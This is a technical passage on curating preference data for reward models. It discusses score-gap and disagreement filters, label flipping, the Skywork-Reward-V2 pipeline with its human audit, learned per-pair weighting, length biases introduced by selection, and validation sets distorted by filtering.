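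The paper compares this rule with one that uses the difference in the overall score. When 20 or 40 per cent of the pairs were discarded, the two rules led to almost the same performance on two tests of instruction following. When 90 per cent were discarded, performance fell sharply on both tests under either rule. The paper concludes that some of the harder pairs are worth keeping.

The first result compares two filters, so it doesn't show that filtering is as good as using every pair. The second result could also be due to the smaller dataset, since discarding 90 per cent leaves only about 13,000 pairs. Training on a random subset of that size would have shown how much of the harm came from losing hard pairs and how much from having less data.

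### Dropping or flipping disputed pairs

Another filter compares each label with a second model's scores for the two responses. If the model scores the rejected response higher, the developer drops the pair or flips it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Flipping keeps the text in the training set, but it only helps if the model is right more often than the label.

The benefit of flipping labels depends on what fraction of the flipped labels are correct. When a reward model gives both responses the same score, a label that is correct with probability $q$ moves the model in the right direction $2q - 1$ times as strongly, on average, as a label that is certainly correct. The flipped pairs therefore have 84 per cent of the full effect if 92 per cent of the flips are correct, but only 14 per cent if 57 per cent are correct. If fewer than 50 per cent are correct, the flipped pairs move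 the model in the wrong direction on average.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are random. A model's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and the filter copies that pattern into the data. Suppose the longer response wins 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the filter model is biased towards longer responses. It disagrees with 150 of the 400 labels for shorter responses but only 50 of the 600 for longer ones. Dropping those 200 pairs raises the longer response's share of wins from 60 to 69 per cent, and flipping their labels raises it to 70 per cent. A reward model trained on either dataset would rely on length even more than one trained on the original labels.

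### Curation by people and models together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest public test of these filters. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contained some text written by language models. The developers kept 26 million pairs and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on them.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs over eight rounds. Annotators could use search engines and language models to check labels but had to make the final decision themselves. After each round, the developers tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved fewer for each pair it got right, such as three if it gave the correct label a probability of 0.7. A group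 of language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt.

The second stage was automated. The developers trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its label matched the gold model's ranking and that of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. The judges ran only on pairs where the best reward model contradicted the label, which saved a great deal of computing. About 14 million pairs failed the filter, and the developers later tried flipping their labels.

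The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, suggest that most of the improvement came from the human labels. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eighth round for an early version of the data with 16 million pairs.

| Curation method | Average score | With disputed pairs flipped and added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Reward model and language models, no human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
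| Full method with people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Flipping added 4 points when human labels guided the filter and almost nothing when they didn't. In seven of the eight earlier results without human guidance, including the starting point, flipping slightly lowered the score. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial data. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 per cent of the early version of the dataset, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

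The benefit of human checking depended heavily on the information and tools annotators had. In a smaller experiment, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Adding pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good response to that prompt needed, and 74.2 when they had the notes and could also use search engines and language models. A second annotator with no more information than the first apparently adds little.

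With the full 26 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded pool raised the average to 88.6, with gains on every benchmark. Reinforcement learning on the same Llama model produced an average of 40.9 on four chat tests with the new reward model, compared with 31.6 with the previous Skywork reward model of the same size. That gain can't be credited to filtering alone, because the new reward model was also trained on hundreds of times as many pairs.

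### The audit against human judgement

To check the second stage, the developers took random samples of kept and flipped pairs and asked people which response was better. They repeated this with other reward models as the filter.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Two earlier Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
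| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Flipping labels with an ordinary reward model is risky, as the first row shows. The earlier 8-billion-parameter model scores 92.5 per cent on RewardBench, but people agreed with its flips only slightly more often than chance. Combining two such models barely helped, probably because they were trained on similar data and made similar mistakes.

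*Skywork-Reward-V2* doesn't give the number of pairs that people checked, so the table has no margins of error. The whole project had fewer than 20 annotators. If some of them also did the audit, their shared habits would raise agreement with a gold model trained on their labels. Its limitations section says that the developers did not rigorously verify the flipped pool and that not all the discarded pairs were wrong.

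The method also favours clear preferences. Annotators prioritised pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The reward model is therefore trained on fewer cases in which people want different things. Benchmarks tend to leave out such cases too, so we can't tell from high benchmark scores whether excluding them did any harm.

### Learning a weight for each pair

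A filter gives every pair a weight of 0 or 1. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, allow any weight from zero upwards. They learn the weights from a target set, a small collection of carefully labelled pairs from the intended use. If $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on training pair $i$, the reward model minimises the weighted loss

$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

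and the weights are the solution of a second problem:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; L_{\text{target}}\bigl(\theta(w)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta(w)$ denotes the parameters produced by training with weights $w$. Importance weighting corrects the proportions of different kinds of text. Learned weights can also correct for bad labels, because a mislabeled pair tends to make the reward model worse on the target set.

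Trying every combination of weights is impossible, so the method works out how a small change in each weight would affect the target loss. The calculation is simple for a single training step. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\sum_i w_i \nabla\ell_i(\theta)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\; \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

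If a pair's gradient points the same way as the target set's, training on the pair also lowers the target loss, so the pair's weight should rise. The weight should fall if the gradients point in opposite directions.

It is hard to judge a pair's effect on the finished model from a single training step, and Driss and colleagues found that looking only one step ahead worked much worse than looking further ahead. They usually divide a training run into ten segments, compute the derivative through all the steps of a segment, and adjust the pairs' weights before the next one. Every weight starts at 1, and they repeat the whole run several times.

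The main experiment used 155,577 votes from Arena users and a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The target set had 6,796 pairs about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the mathematics, and the test set had another 6,796. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of three existing methods. Those methods estimate how much each training pair helps on the target set and keep the highest-ranked share. Learned weights also had the lowest loss with three other training pools, by 0.025 to 0.033.

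The loss without weighting was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of a reward model that gives every response the same score, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Because the comparison uses loss instead of accuracy, some of the gain may come from better-calibrated confidence rather than from ranking more pairs correctly.

A developer who has good target pairs could train on them directly instead of using them to learn weights. Driss and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of STEM pairs between the two uses. Setting aside 250 pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them, for every total they tested.

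Learned weights also made model-written labels more useful. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the Arena pairs and agreed with the human votes 68 per cent of the time. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone without weighting, but with weighting the mixture did better than either source. In another test, Driss and colleagues added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or other bad actors, and the weights of those pairs gradually fell during training.

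The method can overfit the target set. When the target was a set of 3,000 expert-level Arena pairs, the first few adjustments to the weights lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while the target loss kept falling. The developer therefore needs separate pairs to decide when to stop adjusting the weights. Driss and colleagues also tried a different target, choosing weights that helped the reward model rank language models by overall quality. This raised its rank correlation with human results from 0.541 to 0.625. But in the earlier experiment with nine reward models, that ability was almost useless for predicting policy quality, so it would be a poor target for RLHF.

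Learning the weights takes a lot of compute. With 77,000 pairs and the smallest model, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours to become competitive with the alternatives. Reusing the weights for larger models saves compute. Driss and colleagues learned weights for 50,000 pairs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them unchanged to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weights lowered the test loss at every size.

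They also replaced the separate weight for each pair with a formula that computes the weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and the two responses. The formula has 4,609 parameters regardless of the number of pairs, and it can weight pairs that arrive later. They fitted it on the smaller dataset, and it still helped when they applied it to the full set of Arena votes. None of these experiments trained a policy, so it is unknown whether the improvement carries over to RLHF.

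### What selection did to response length

The three selection methods did badly when they kept only a small share of the data. Driss and colleagues counted how often the preferred response in the kept pairs was the shorter one, measured in characters. In the full pool, the preferred response was shorter in 40.3 per cent of pairs.

| Selection method | Favouring the shorter response, 10% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Favouring the shorter response, 90% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
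|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.739 | 41.7% | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.764 | 41.3% | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.023 | 40.1% | 0.619 |
| Random | 39.9% | – | – | – |

(The paper's main text describes the selected preferences as skewed towards longer responses, but these counts from its appendix show the opposite.)

After TracIn removed 90 per cent of the pairs, the shorter response was the preferred one in four fifths of the rest. A reward model can easily learn to favour shorter responses, and it then makes confident mistakes wherever people prefer the longer one. That would explain losses far above 0.693. However, filtering with influence functions led to an equally high loss with a much smaller skew towards short responses, so length can't be the whole explanation. Driss and colleagues say that their audit describes the selected data and doesn't establish what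 caused the losses.

None of the three methods uses length as a criterion, so a filter can create a length bias that the original data didn't have. The developer will only notice this bias by measuring the length skew again after filtering.

### Validation data that passed the same filter

Like a length limit, a score-gap filter can raise validation accuracy without improving the reward model, because it removes the pairs hardest to judge. Filters based on disagreement can have a larger effect. If a filter model agrees with 70 per cent of the validation labels, for example, and the developer removes or flips the other 30 per cent, the filter model's validation accuracy rises from 70 to 100 per cent.

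| Reward model | Original labels | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter model itself | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A new model that agrees with the filter model on 95% of pairs | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| A new model that agrees with the filter model on 80% of pairs | 74% | 89% | 80% |

The filter model gets a perfect score on the filtered data by construction. Of the two new models, the one that imitates the filter more closely scores higher on the filtered data but lower on the original labels. A developer who used the filtered data to choose between them would pick the wrong one, because that data measures how well a reward model imitates the filter.

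Confidence can be misleading too. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models on unfiltered pairs and found that actual accuracy was about the same with and without the filter. The filter did raise "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the chosen response. Wider score gaps alone can raise this number. If a model orders 70 per cent of pairs correctly with a gap of 1 in every pair, its calibrated accuracy is 59 per cent. Doubling every score raises it to 65 per cent without changing the order of any pair.

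Bad labels in the validation set are still a problem because they limit the accuracy any reward model can reach. It is safer to have several people rejudge the disputed pairs without seeing the filter model's prediction, and to relabel a random sample of the undisputed pairs in the same way. Checking only the disputed pairs would correct errors where the filter model disagrees with the annotators but miss those where both are wrong.
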